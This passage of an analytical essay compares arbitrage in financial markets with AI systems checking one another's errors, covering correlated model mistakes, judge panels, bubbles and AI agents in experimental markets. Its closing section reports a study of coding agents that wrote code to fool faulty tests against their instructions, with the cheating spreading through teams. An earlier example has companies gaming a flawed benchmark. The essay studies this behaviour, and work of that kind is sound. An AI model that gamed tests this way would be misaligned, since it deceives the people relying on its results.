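all-wrong rate = π + (1 − π)αᵐ

With π at 5 per cent and α at 30 per cent, three models all fail on 7.6 per cent of questions and ten models on 5.0 per cent. Another fifty would make no visible difference. Chen's data fit this pattern, because the gap between the predicted and actual rates grew as the pool got larger.

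Seventeen problems is a small number, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. A wrong answer key, or a grading program that misreads correct answers, would also make every model appear to have failed. Chen found and fixed one such fault in an earlier version of the grader. Others may remain, since the best single model scored only 83.6 per cent, which is surprisingly low for leading models in 2026 on problems like these. If grading faults explain even half of the 17 cases, most of the gap disappears.

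Other small tests also support this. All 18 models tested on 63 hard programming problems failed the same five. At least one of 52 models answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions correctly, but with so many models, some would be right by guessing. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and had five AI judges grade the written answers, every model failed the same ten. People who ask an assistant about pension rules rarely give it options to choose from, so the written version is the better guide to how often all assistants fail.

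Even when one model has the right answer, that answer still has to be selected. Chen tested four routers, programs that read a question and choose a model to answer it. On a mixture of standard tests with a pool of 15 models, the best single model scored 92.3 per cent, and a perfect router would have scored 96.7 per cent. The best router captured 9 per cent of that possible gain, too little to distinguish from zero. Two others did worse than always using the best single model. The fourth, a language model given a description of each model's strengths, chose the best single model every time.

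The routers saw only the question. Someone comparing the finished answers has more information, and someone who can test them has even more. Chen's result shows that it is hard to know in advance which model to trust. A user who has to choose one assistant and never sees the others' answers faces the same difficulty.

### Panels that beat their best member

Other experiments had better results. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel at Amazon that checked whether product descriptions supported particular facts, such as that a laptop stand is silver. The panel had 21 judges, made up of seven models with three different prompts each, and checked 12,726 products. The majority was right 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with 92.1 per cent for the best single judge.

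These 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes by Kohli's formula, hardly more than Kohli's nine judges were. The effective number of votes is therefore not enough to predict whether a panel will beat its best member. Using different model families also helped. Three judges from different families averaged 91.8 per cent, compared with 89.9 per cent for three prompts given to one model.

However, the reference answers partly depended on the panel. A program had written each description to fit a label such as "correct" or "incorrect", and for 88.9 per cent of the products the researchers accepted that label because most of the panel agreed with it. An expert checked 400 of these labels and overturned 12. Adjusted for how often the panel was unanimous, that result suggests that about 2.1 per cent of all products had a wrong label that counted in the panel's favour.

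That correction lowers the panel's accuracy to about 93.1 per cent. The best single judge also loses credit wherever it agreed with a wrong label, but gains credit wherever it chose the right one instead. Assuming it always chose one of those two labels, it would match the panel only if it had chosen the right one for nearly three-quarters of the mislabelled products. The panel's advantage is probably real, though it may be smaller than three points.

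The results may differ because the tasks differ. It is usually clear from a product description whether the item is silver, so many mistakes will be slips that vary from judge to judge and cancel in a vote. Kohli's judges shared a tendency to see contradictions too readily, which voting makes harder to correct. "Contradiction" was the correct label for 16.5 per cent of items, but wrongly choosing it accounted for 51 per cent of the mistakes on items that every judge got wrong.

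Chen also found a benefit from variety among models of similar quality. In one test, three answers from different models beat three attempts by the best single model by 2.7 percentage points on average, and the variety helped in all 60 ways of dividing the data. On the competition maths problems the gain was 2.0 points, which could be chance. Chen also tried all 455 possible groups of three from the pool of 15 models, regardless of quality. On average, the majority did worse than the best member of the group, and on hard questions it did 10 points worse, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one.

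This fits the formula for false agreement, which depends on both accuracy and correlation. A new competitor helps correct errors most if it is about as accurate as the existing systems but fails on different questions.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Models with a common origin make more similar errors. In the larger of Kim and colleagues' two sets of questions, models from the same company chose the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often than others, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often, after controlling for other differences such as accuracy. But together, the factors the researchers measured explained only about a third of the variation between pairs of models in that set.

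Shared training data is a natural explanation for much of the rest, since developers all draw on the public web, just as the quantitative funds all studied the same price records. None of the AI studies tested this directly. A good test would train similar models on separate collections of text and measure whether their errors differed more than those of models trained on the same text.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which could pass on that model's mistakes. The evidence that it causes shared errors is also indirect. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to keep distillation from distorting their results, but a company could still have trained its model on a competitor's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong,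 and they knew of no public link between the two. Models trained separately would hardly ever match so closely, so one may have learned from the other, or both products may use the same underlying model.

Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar errors, especially among instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests. They also looked at models with Mamba, an alternative to the usual internal design, and concluded that a new design alone may not make errors more varied. Both results suggest that training matters more than design, but they describe this part of their work as preliminary.

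It is also possible that some questions are simply misleading, so that any capable system would tend to get them wrong in the same way. Kohli tested a version of this by grouping items according to how much people disagreed about them. This explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. But questions that are hard for people and questions that are hard for language models may be different ones, so the test could miss much of the effect. (In all of these studies the models answered separately, so errors that spread from one AI agent to another would come on top.)

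The problem is clearest when several products run on the same underlying model. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, use a mathematical model with illustrative numbers to show that adding more AI agents does not reduce the risk from a fault in a shared base model. If three of the five pension assistants licensed the same model, savers who compared them all would see five brand names but get at most three independent answers. They could find this out by comparing the assistants' mistakes on questions with known answers, as Kim and colleagues did with the models from Google and Writer.

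## When the truth arrives too late to reward the checker

A checker that avoids the common mistake may still wait years for proof that it was right. It earns a reward only if that proof arrives within its horizon, the time a trader or checker has to be proved right.

Unilever's shares show how much a trader's time horizon can matter. Unilever consisted of two companies, one Dutch and one British, that ran a single business and shared its profits equally. In January 1980 the Dutch shares were about 10 per cent too cheap relative to the British ones. The gap reached 39 per cent in August 1981, according to *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies* (de Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk, 2009), but by May 1983 it had fallen to half its January 1980 level. A trader who bet in January 1980 that the gap would narrow would have looked badly wrong nineteen months later, before being proved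 right in May 1983.

### A risk that comes only from other people's opinions

That trade carries what De Long and colleagues call noise-trader risk. The beliefs that made the price wrong may become more extreme before they fade, and a trader who has to sell in the meantime takes a loss.

Their model contains no other risk. Two assets pay the same fixed income, r, in every period. Anyone can exchange the first asset for one unit of goods at any time, so its price is always 1. Nobody can convert the second asset into anything, so its price depends on what the next buyer will pay. People buy assets when young and must sell them to the next generation when old. A share μ of each generation are noise traders, who misjudge the next period's price by a random amount ρ, with average ρ* and variance σ². The other traders make no mistakes, but they can't know what the next generation's noise traders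 will believe. The price of the second asset is then:

p = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − gμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²)

The 1 is the asset's fundamental value. The next two terms are the effects of the noise traders' current and usual moods. The last term is a discount for the risk that the next generation will be gloomier, and g measures how much people dislike risk.

Suppose noise traders are right on average, so ρ* is zero, and make up half the market. With r at 5 per cent, σ at 0.1 and g at 2, the discount is 0.09, and it would quadruple if σ doubled. At a discount of 0.09, the second asset sells for about 0.91 on average, although it pays the same as the one that sells for 1.

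This contradicts the first half of Friedman and Fama's argument, that informed traders hold prices close to value. The second half is that noise traders lose their money and disappear, but in the model they can earn more on average than informed traders if they are moderately too optimistic. Their optimism makes them hold more of the risky asset, which is cheap because their changes of mind deter other buyers. If they are much too optimistic, they bid the price up and lose this advantage. Noise traders also take on so much risk that a few may become very rich while most end up poor, so the result does not show that they would survive in the long run.

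These results depend on traders having horizons too short to wait for the price to recover. De Long and colleagues suggest that frequent reviews of money managers have a similar effect on real traders. As horizons lengthen, the price approaches 1. The risk is a serious obstacle only if mistaken beliefs last at least about as long as the traders' horizon.

### Waiting for the next trader

A trader who has to sell before the truth becomes public may still profit if other traders discover it soon enough. Dow and Gorton (*Arbitrage Chains*, 1993) study traders who have news about a distant event but can hold an asset for only a limited time. Such a trader buys only if another informed trader is likely to push the price up before the first one has to sell.

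Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth $110 after a court ruling in five years. Each trader can hold it for only one year, and buying and selling it costs $3. A trader who buys one year before the ruling is certain to make $7.

A trader who buys two years before the ruling has to sell before it. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that another informed trader will have pushed the price to $105 by then. The expected gain is $2.50, which doesn't cover the cost, so nobody buys two years ahead. A trader with the same news three years ahead foresees this and doesn't buy either. The price doesn't reflect the news for four years, even if somebody knew it from the start. If the chance of another informed trader arriving were 80 per cent, the expected gain would be $4, and buying would start at least a year earlier.

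Short horizons can also change which information traders study. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein argue in *Herd on the Street* that short-term speculators may all study the same information, because they profit from learning what other informed traders also know. These speculators may even study information unrelated to an asset's value.

### What waiting costs

Waiting can be expensive even for a trader whom nobody forces to sell. A short seller pays a fee for as long as the borrowed shares are outstanding, and the trade ties up capital. Suppose a trade is certain to gain 10 per cent when two prices meet, and keeping it open costs 4 per cent a year:

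| Time until the prices meet | Profit or loss |
|---|---|
| 6 months | +8% |
| 1 year | +6% |
| 2 years | +2% |
| 3 years | −2% |
| 5 years | −10% |

The trader is equally right about the value in all five cases. *Holding Costs and Equilibrium Arbitrage* (Tuckman and Vila, 1993) models such holding costs and finds that arbitrageurs reduce pricing errors but don't eliminate them, and that they correct the prices of long-term assets least.

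Traders usually don't know in advance how long they will wait. Franzoni's lecture notes summarise a study of 82 cases like 3Com's, in which a company's shares cost less than its stake in a subsidiary was worth. The prices took 236 days on average to correct, with a range of one day to 2,796. In about 30 per cent of cases they never corrected, for instance because of a bankruptcy or a takeover.

### Royal Dutch and Shell

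The Royal Dutch trade that hurt Long-Term Capital Management had no date by which the two share prices had to come into line. Royal Dutch and Shell had split their group's income 60 to 40 since 1907, so a market that valued Shell at $40 billion should have valued Royal Dutch at $60 billion. If it valued Royal Dutch at $66 billion, those shares were 10 per cent too expensive, and a trader could short them and buy Shell.

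Between January 1980 and October 2002, the average size of the gap, in either direction, was 10 per cent. On the logarithmic scale that de Jong and colleagues use, Royal Dutch ranged from 36 per cent too cheap to 20 per cent too expensive. They considered taxes, currencies, time zones and flaws in the contract between the companies, and concluded that none was likely to explain gaps this large and changeable. Both shares were also easy to trade and fairly easy to borrow.

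But nobody could exchange a Royal Dutch share for Shell shares. Bedi, Richards and Tennant (2003), in *The Characteristics and Trading Behaviour of Dual-Listed Companies*, think this is probably why traders did not close the gap. They compare such twin shares with certificates traded in New York that represent foreign shares. Holders can swap a certificate for the share itself, and the two prices stay almost equal, while owners of twin shares have to wait for other investors to change their minds.

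De Jong and colleagues simulated trades in twelve pairs of twin companies. The trader bets on convergence when the gap passes 5 per cent and closes the trade when it falls to 1 per cent, or when a deadline arrives:

| Deadline | Trades | Trades that lost money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 309 | 170 (55%) |
| 3 months | 205 | 77 (38%) |
| 1 year | 156 | 17 (11%) |
| None | 138 | 1 (1%) |

The table exaggerates the effect of the deadline somewhat. Traders with short deadlines pay fees more often, which explains some of their losses, and the last row leaves out trades that were still open when the data ended. Even so, the difference is large. Without a deadline, half the trades lasted about a month or less, but the longest lasted almost nine years. In 20 of the 138 trades, the trader had to sell part of the position because the gap had widened and the broker wanted more collateral.

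Traders could have reduced the danger by betting on many unrelated gaps, and De Long and colleagues accept that noise-trader risk would then matter little. But there were only twelve pairs of twins, and their gaps often moved together. The correlation between Royal Dutch's gap and Unilever's was 0.86.

Six of the twelve pairs later announced that they would merge their shares, which gave traders the date they had lacked. The gap at the bank Dexia fell from 9.2 to 0.1 per cent in one day, and at the insurer Zürich it fell from 8.3 to 0.3 per cent in two days. At the engineering company ABB it only halved, to 5.6 per cent, but some shareholders were due a special payment that could explain part of the rest. Traders had evidently known about these gaps, since they closed them as soon as they knew how long they would have to wait. A merger also ends any doubt about whether the two companies will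 keep sharing profits as agreed, which may explain part of the effect, though De Jong and colleagues found little sign of such doubts.

Royal Dutch's premium disappeared in the spring of 2001, well before any merger. Bedi and colleagues report that the average gap was 9.5 per cent from 1980 to 1995 and 4.7 per cent after a prominent paper publicised the mispricing in 1999. But that paper also covered Unilever, whose gap narrowed only from 8.9 to 8.1 per cent, so publicity by itself probably did little to close such gaps.

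The two companies merged on 20 July 2005, leaving only one company to value. Investors had complained that the old structure hindered transparency and accountability, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Royal Dutch, Shell unification completed* (2005), and the group had cut its estimate of its oil reserves in 2004. So the companies themselves ended the arrangement, for reasons that had little to do with arbitrage.

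### How long AI errors take to prove

A short horizon stops an AI checker from correcting an error only if proof of the error arrives after the horizon ends. How long proof takes depends on the kind of error. The delays below are rough estimates, not measurements.

| Error | What proves it | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Code that fails a sound test | Running the test | Seconds to hours |
| Hidden software defect | Finding a case that triggers it | Months or years to find, then often quick to prove |
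| Bad forecasts | Enough of the forecast dates arriving | Months or longer |
| Harmful medical or policy advice | Comparing people or places that followed it with others that did not | Years, or never |

When a defect is hidden, most of the delay comes before anyone knows about it. The flaw in the signature scheme HAWK went unnoticed for two years, but was quick to prove once Anthropic's model had found it. A better checker can shorten this kind of delay, but a trader who studied Royal Dutch twice as hard would not have made its price converge sooner.

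A checker may recognise an error in a forecast immediately and still be unable to prove it. Suppose a rival's model gives a 70 per cent chance to events that really have a 50 per cent chance. One outcome proves almost nothing, because it could easily happen at either probability. The checker would need the results of about fifty such forecasts to have a good chance of showing that the model is overconfident. If the forecasts are all about next year's elections, the checker has to wait until those elections are held.

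Medical and policy advice can be even harder to check. If an assistant recommends a supplement that slightly raises the risk of heart disease, the harm appears years later and looks like ordinary heart disease. To detect it, researchers would have to compare many people who took the supplement with similar people who did not. If a government follows bad advice on interest rates, no one can observe how the same country would have fared without it.

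The delay that matters is the time until a sceptical client can see proof of the error, and that proof may be available long before the harm occurs. In the pension example, the tax bills take months to arrive, but a checker can quote the sixty-day rule from the law on the first day.

### Short-lived models and longer-lived companies

AI models are often withdrawn before the slowest of these errors are discovered. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025. Developers could use GPT-4.5 through OpenAI's programming interface for less than five months, from February to July 2025. If advice from either model takes five years to prove wrong, it will be too late for users to respond by switching to a competitor's model. OpenAI can say that its current model is better, whether or not that model makes the same mistake.

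Training leaves even less time for the truth to emerge. A developer that wants to reward a model for good advice has to judge the advice before training ends, even if its results won't be known for years. The developer can use old questions with known outcomes, but the model may have read about those outcomes in its training data. It is easier to reward what someone can judge immediately, such as code that passes a test or an answer that a reviewer likes. This could produce checkers that are good at catching errors that show up quickly but poor at catching those that show up late, though this is an inference from how training works.

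A team that runs a checker and has its budget reviewed every year may not get credit for a finding that takes six years to confirm, unless other respected checkers endorse it sooner. Like the traders in Dow and Gorton's model, the team may not start an investigation if it doubts that anyone will follow. It may prefer to look for errors its rivals are already investigating, because those are likely to bring recognition soonest. The comparison with traders is imperfect, because the team's published report remains available after its budget runs out, and somebody else can take up the argument years later.

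There is little direct evidence that short horizons stop AI companies from correcting one another. The studies of twin shares measured how deadlines affect traders, and they apply to AI only by analogy. The flaw in HAWK and the confirmed vulnerabilities in curl fit the argument, because their finders did not have to wait years for proof. But a list of recent successes would leave out errors that take years to prove even if the argument were wrong, because nobody has had time to prove them. A better test would track a rival's errors from the day a company notices them, and compare how often the company publishes those it can prove at once with how often it publishes the rest. Researchers would need the companies' internal records to run this test.

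Late proof can still reward the checker, because a company can outlive many generations of its models and may value its reputation for being right. It can publish a dated report now and point to it when the proof arrives. Unlike a short seller, who must pay to keep a position open, the company spends almost nothing while it waits.

The reward for exposing an error shrinks the longer it takes to be proved right. Suppose that exposing an error costs a company $60,000, as in the pension example, and that eventually being proved right brings in $150,000 of business. The company discounts future income at 10 per cent a year. Each year it also has a 10 per cent chance of losing the credit, because it has left the business or nobody remembers who raised the alarm.

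| Proof arrives after | Value of the reward today | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | $150,000 | +$90,000 |
| 1 year | $123,000 | +$63,000 |
| 3 years | $82,000 | +$22,000 |
| 5 years | $55,000 | −$5,000 |

If the company were certain to keep the credit, a five-year wait would still leave a profit of about $33,000. An established company with careful records and loyal clients can therefore pursue errors that take much longer to prove than any of its models will last. A start-up that has to raise money again next year probably can't. Neither kind of company gains from an error that nobody can ever prove.

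The mergers of twin companies suggest setting an earlier date as another remedy. A checker and the company it criticises could agree to let an independent panel rule on their dispute within three months. The checker would then be paid for convincing the panel, so this would help only if the panel were good at recognising errors before events exposed them.

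## When joining an error pays better than exposing it

A checker that can wait for proof may still gain more in the meantime by going along with the error. Traders face this choice in a bubble. Someone who knows a share is overpriced can sell it at once or hold it while the price rises and try to sell just before the crash.

### Why informed traders may stay in a bubble

Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, model the choice between joining an error and exposing it. Their informed traders together have enough money to end the bubble and can wait as long as they like.

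At first the price grows quickly for a good reason, such as a useful new technology. At some unknown moment the asset's value stops keeping up, but enthusiastic investors keep pushing the price up as before. The informed traders notice this one after another. Each knows the price is too high but doesn't know how many others noticed earlier. Once a certain share of them have sold, the price falls back to the asset's value. If too few sell, the bubble bursts by itself at a maximum size.

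A trader who sells early misses further gains, and one who stays risks the crash. Selling becomes the better choice when

h × β > g − r

Here h is the trader's estimate of the chance of a crash in the next month, β is the fraction of the price that a crash would wipe out, g is the monthly growth of the price and r is the monthly interest on cash. Suppose the price grows 2 percentage points a month faster than cash. If a crash would wipe out 40 per cent of the price, staying invested pays as long as the chance of a crash next month is below 5 per cent. If it would wipe out only 10 per cent, staying pays as long as that chance is below 20 per cent. Informed traders therefore have little reason to leave early in a bubble, when a crash would wipe out only a small fraction of the price.

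If everyone knew when the bubble began, it could not grow at all. Each trader would want to sell just before the others, so the planned date of sale would move back step by step to the beginning. This doesn't happen because traders discover the bubble at different times. Levin (2006), in notes also called *Bubbles and Crashes*, points out that when the last trader has noticed, everyone knows the price is too high, but not everyone knows that everyone knows. It takes as long again for everyone to know that, and traders never become completely certain about what the others know.

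The model also gives the size of the bubble when the traders burst it. Suppose they take five years to notice and half of them must sell. Enough of them then know about the bubble after 30 months. A trader who is about to sell reasons that the crash could come at any point in the next 30 months, which puts the chance for the coming month at about 4 per cent. With growth of 2 points a month, staying pays until the bubble makes up about half of the price. The exact formula is:

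β* = (g − r)(1 − e^(−ληκ)) / λ

β* is the bubble's share of the price at the crash, η is the number of months until all the traders have noticed, κ is the fraction who must sell, and λ is the monthly chance that value stops keeping up. The table uses invented numbers, with λ at 1 per cent.

| All have noticed after | Fraction who must sell | Enough have noticed after | Each then waits | Bubble's share of the price at the crash |
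|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Half | 6 months | 6 days | 12% |
| 5 years | Half | 30 months | 6.5 months | 52% |
| 5 years | Four-fifths | 48 months | 24 months | 76% |

If the news spreads within a year, the traders correct the price almost as soon as they can. But when it spreads slowly and most of them have to act to correct the price, each one knowingly holds an overpriced asset for two years.

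The traders are waiting for one another, so a public announcement can start a crash even if it contains no new information about value. Each trader learns from it that the others have heard it too. In a companion paper, *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (2002), Abreu and Brunnermeier show that uncertainty about when others will act also delays traders who pay to keep a position open. They distinguish this synchronization risk from noise-trader risk.

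### Hedge funds and technology shares

The fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales quadrupled in value over about two years up to March 2000. By the end of that year, they had lost more than half of those gains.

Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, examined the holdings of 53 hedge fund managers, using the quarterly reports that large investors must file. The managers put a larger proportion of their money into technology stocks than the market as a whole did. Their exposure, relative to the market's, peaked in September 1999, about six months before prices did. The filings leave out short positions, but the funds' returns show no sign that they offset these holdings by betting against technology stocks.

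A portfolio copying the managers' technology holdings would have beaten comparable shares by about 4.5 per cent a quarter. The managers tended to sell individual shares before they fell and move into others that were still rising. They had no such success outside technology. Brunnermeier and Nagel infer that the managers were not simply unaware of the bubble. The timing suggests that they could predict other investors' moods, but a manager could do that without believing the whole sector was overpriced.

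These managers could hardly have ended the bubble by themselves. At the end of March 2000, those who filed reports together held about $49 billion of American shares, while Nasdaq shares had been worth more than $5 trillion in 1999. If the informed traders had enough money to end it, as the model assumes, they must have included many larger institutions. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) offers some support for this. Several kinds of institutions bought technology shares heavily from 1997 and then sold across the board in March 2000, while individuals bought faster than before.

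Joining the bubble was also risky. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund for George Soros, knew technology shares were overvalued but stayed in, and he resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. He said, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." Tiger, which had stayed out, had closed the month before.

### The same choice for an AI company

A company that makes AI systems faces a similar choice when its sales depend on a flawed score. In an invented example, five coding assistants compete on a public benchmark of 1,000 tasks. On 50 of the tasks the test is wrong, so only code written to game it will pass. Every assistant solves 900 of the other 950 tasks, and four also pass the 50 faulty tests.

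| What the fifth company does | Its score | Its rivals' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules and says nothing | 900 | 950 |
| Fools the tests too | 950 | 950 |
| Exposes the fault, and the organiser drops the 50 tasks | 900 | 900 |
| Exposes the fault, and the organiser disqualifies the cheats | 900 | None |

The fifth company can catch up with its rivals by either fooling the tests or exposing the fault. Fooling the tests works immediately, while exposing the fault takes effort and depends on how the organiser responds. Exposure benefits the company more only if the organiser punishes the companies that exploited the fault. Once the fifth company has exploited it too, it also has a reason to oppose an investigation.

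A company that games a benchmark loses only if somebody finds out and customers or organisers care. A trader in a bubble, by contrast, has to sell before a crash that is bound to come, and Druckenmiller's fund lost money because it didn't.

### AI forecasters paid for matching the price

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied AI agents in a market where forecasts largely make themselves come true. They repeated an experiment that economists had run with people and published in 2008. Six agents advise pension funds and forecast the price of a share over 50 periods. The share pays 3 per period on average and cash earns 5 per cent, so the share is worth 3 ÷ 0.05, or 60. The agents know both numbers but not the rule that sets the price:

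price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) ÷ 1.05

The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and about 79 if everyone forecasts 80. An agent earns up to 1,300 points a period, depending on how close its forecast was to the price, and nothing if it missed by 7 or more.

Suppose five agents keep forecasting 80. If the sixth forecasts 60, the price drops to about 76. This moves the price towards value, but the sixth agent's forecast is about 16 below the price and it earns nothing, while the other five earn about 850 each. If the sixth agent forecasts 80 instead, the price returns to about 79 and the agent earns about 1,280.

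Pay in this experiment never depends on what the share is worth. Agents can't buy at 60 and sell at 80, or wait for a final payment based on the share's value. An agent that joins the crowd therefore makes the best forecast, even though it helps keep the price wrong. The experiment is informative about AI systems whose rewards depend on agreement, but it can't show whether AI systems would correct a price if doing so were profitable.

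The researchers first put each of 15 models in markets with five copies of itself. They counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. The human results come from the original experiment.

| Six agents of this kind | Markets with a bubble | Average peak price |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5 of 6 | 790 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 919 |
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 913 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 428 |
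| GPT-4o Mini | 0 of 6 | 95 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 of 6 | 61 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0 of 6 | 60 |

Five of the 15 models produced bubbles at least some of the time. Three of the more advanced ones, GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini Flash, kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven avoided bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts. Saxena and colleagues think only models of middling ability produce bubbles, because weaker models do not project trends forward in a sophisticated enough way and stronger ones work out the value and forecast that. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

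Including two advanced models in a mixed market did not reliably prevent bubbles. The researchers combined six different models, including the advanced Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini. Only two of the six had produced bubbles among their own copies, but 26 of the 50 runs with this group had one. In six of those 26, the first half was fairly calm and the price took off later. The price sometimes rose higher than it could have if both advanced models had kept forecasting 60, so at least one of them must have abandoned that forecast.

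To see how advanced models adapted, the researchers placed one at a time among five Qwen3-14B agents. Every such market had a bubble. Both advanced models began by forecasting 60 but switched to following the trend after this earned them little.

| Sixth agent | Its points per period | Average points of the Qwen agents | Periods for the bubble to reach its peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
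| Gemini-3-Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

With six Qwen agents, bubbles took 6.6 periods to reach their peak and 8.6 to lose half their height. Gemini-3-Flash predicted the other agents' forecasts and adjusted its own to them. It earned the most and made the swings sharper. GPT-5 Mini was more cautious, slowed the bubble, and earned less than the agents whose error it was dampening.

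Gemini-3-Flash may have had an unfair advantage because its training data probably described the original experiment. It sometimes cited the rule that sets the price, which its instructions left out. Qwen3-14B showed no sign of having been trained on the experiment. The difference in earnings between the two advanced models may therefore partly reflect how much of the experiment each had memorized, though GPT-5 Mini could also identify it when asked.

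### AI traders who know what a share is worth

Markets in which agents buy and sell are a closer parallel to arbitrage, because an agent that sells an overpriced share makes a profit. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran such markets with 14 models. Twenty copies of a model traded a single stock for 20 periods. Each copy started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 units at the end. The instructions stated that a share was always worth exactly 14 units.

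In the mixed markets, 12 agents ran on one model and 12 on another. The table shows roughly how far prices were from 14, measured as the square root of the average squared gap.

| Model | In markets of its own copies | In mixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 1.6 |
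| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Mixing models tended to move results towards the middle. Errors were smaller in mixed markets than in markets of identical copies for six of the 14 models, and larger for the other eight. DeepSeek V3, for example, improved the market when paired with GPT-4o Mini, but in some other pairings prices were about as wrong as when the more bubble-prone model traded only with its own copies.

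Ouyang and Sui made overpricing hard to correct by banning short selling. An agent that thought the price too high could only sell the shares it owned. In a mixed market, 12 sensible agents started with 48 shares between them, and once they had sold those to the other 12, they could no longer push the price down. Palm's price in 2000 lasted for a similar reason, since few people could borrow its shares to sell short. The rules also banned borrowing to buy, which limited how high enthusiastic agents could push the price. The experiment therefore can't show what AI arbitrageurs would do if they could sell short and borrow money, as real ones can.

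The agents' notes offer some evidence about their motives. The agents wrote down their plans and lessons in every round, and an AI judge scored these notes from 0 to 1 for signs of 20 kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the score for holding an overpriced share to sell it to someone else was 0.21 higher than at other times. Part of that rise is automatic, since agents can't plan to ride a bubble when there isn't one. Still, the agents knew what the shares were worth, and Ouyang and Sui conclude that many took part in bubbles knowingly. The score for trying to guess when others will sell, the central problem in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, also rose, but only by about 0.05.

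The prompts changed the results considerably. Telling agents to focus on value made bubbles smaller, and encouraging them to chase trends made bubbles larger.

### Experiments in which AI agents behaved better than people

Henning, Ojha and colleagues had earlier run markets with the same share and found much less mispricing (*LLM Trading*, 2025). The price was typically 0.7 from value with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 with GPT-4o, compared with Ouyang and Sui's figures of 4.3 and 5.3. In 19 markets of people, the average price was off by about 21. Of the six models Henning and colleagues tested, only Grok-2 and GPT-3.5 were off by more than 4.

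They also ran three markets that mixed all six models. Prices stayed close to 14 in two of them, and the third had a bubble that peaked lower than the ones people usually produce.

The different results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are surprising because the designs are so similar. Henning and colleagues' markets lasted 30 periods instead of 20, and the instructions or exact model versions may also have differed. Whatever the cause, a single experiment is evidently a poor guide to how a particular model will behave in other markets. Both studies find large differences between models, so it is too strong to claim that AI traders in general either cause bubbles or prevent them.

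Evidence on herding is also mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, reports that AI agents in Federal Reserve experiments followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. It also describes the Fin-Bias study, in which models largely copied the analyst's rating in the document they were reading, even when the rating was fake. According to the survey, nobody has tested which tendency dominates in live markets.

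The Federal Reserve result is compatible with *Machine Spirits*. An agent may trust its own information about what a share is worth and still follow the others when its pay depends on predicting them. In that case, making models judge more independently would do little to stop them from joining an error.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

Some AI agents join an error even when nobody rewards them for it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents received programming problems with one wrong test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code written to fool the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

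When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see any of their teammates' work. It would be easy to conclude that being in a team made them cheat. But the team instructions also included a sentence that the solo agents had not seen, saying that the system would accept any submission that passed the visible tests. Vaid then tested the sentence and the team separately:

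| Agents | Cheated |
|---|---|
| Alone, with the sentence | 30 of 68 |
| In a team, without the sentence | 4 of 68 |

So the sentence explains the early cheating much better than the team does. The agents seem to have taken a description of how the system worked as a guide to what it allowed, even though the sentence did not permit cheating and the instructions still prohibited it.

Once agents could see one another's work, the cheating spread. Among those who saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the shared record also cheated.

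Vaid suggests two explanations. Agents may take the word "accepted" as permission, and the teammate's code also shows them how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. Both probably contribute. Cheating fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The label therefore matters, but most agents still cheated without that approval.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. On another, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

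Warnings worked best before the system had judged the cheat. When an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat at that stage, 20 per cent of agents cheated. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 per cent cheated despite the same warning. In another experiment, where the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two.

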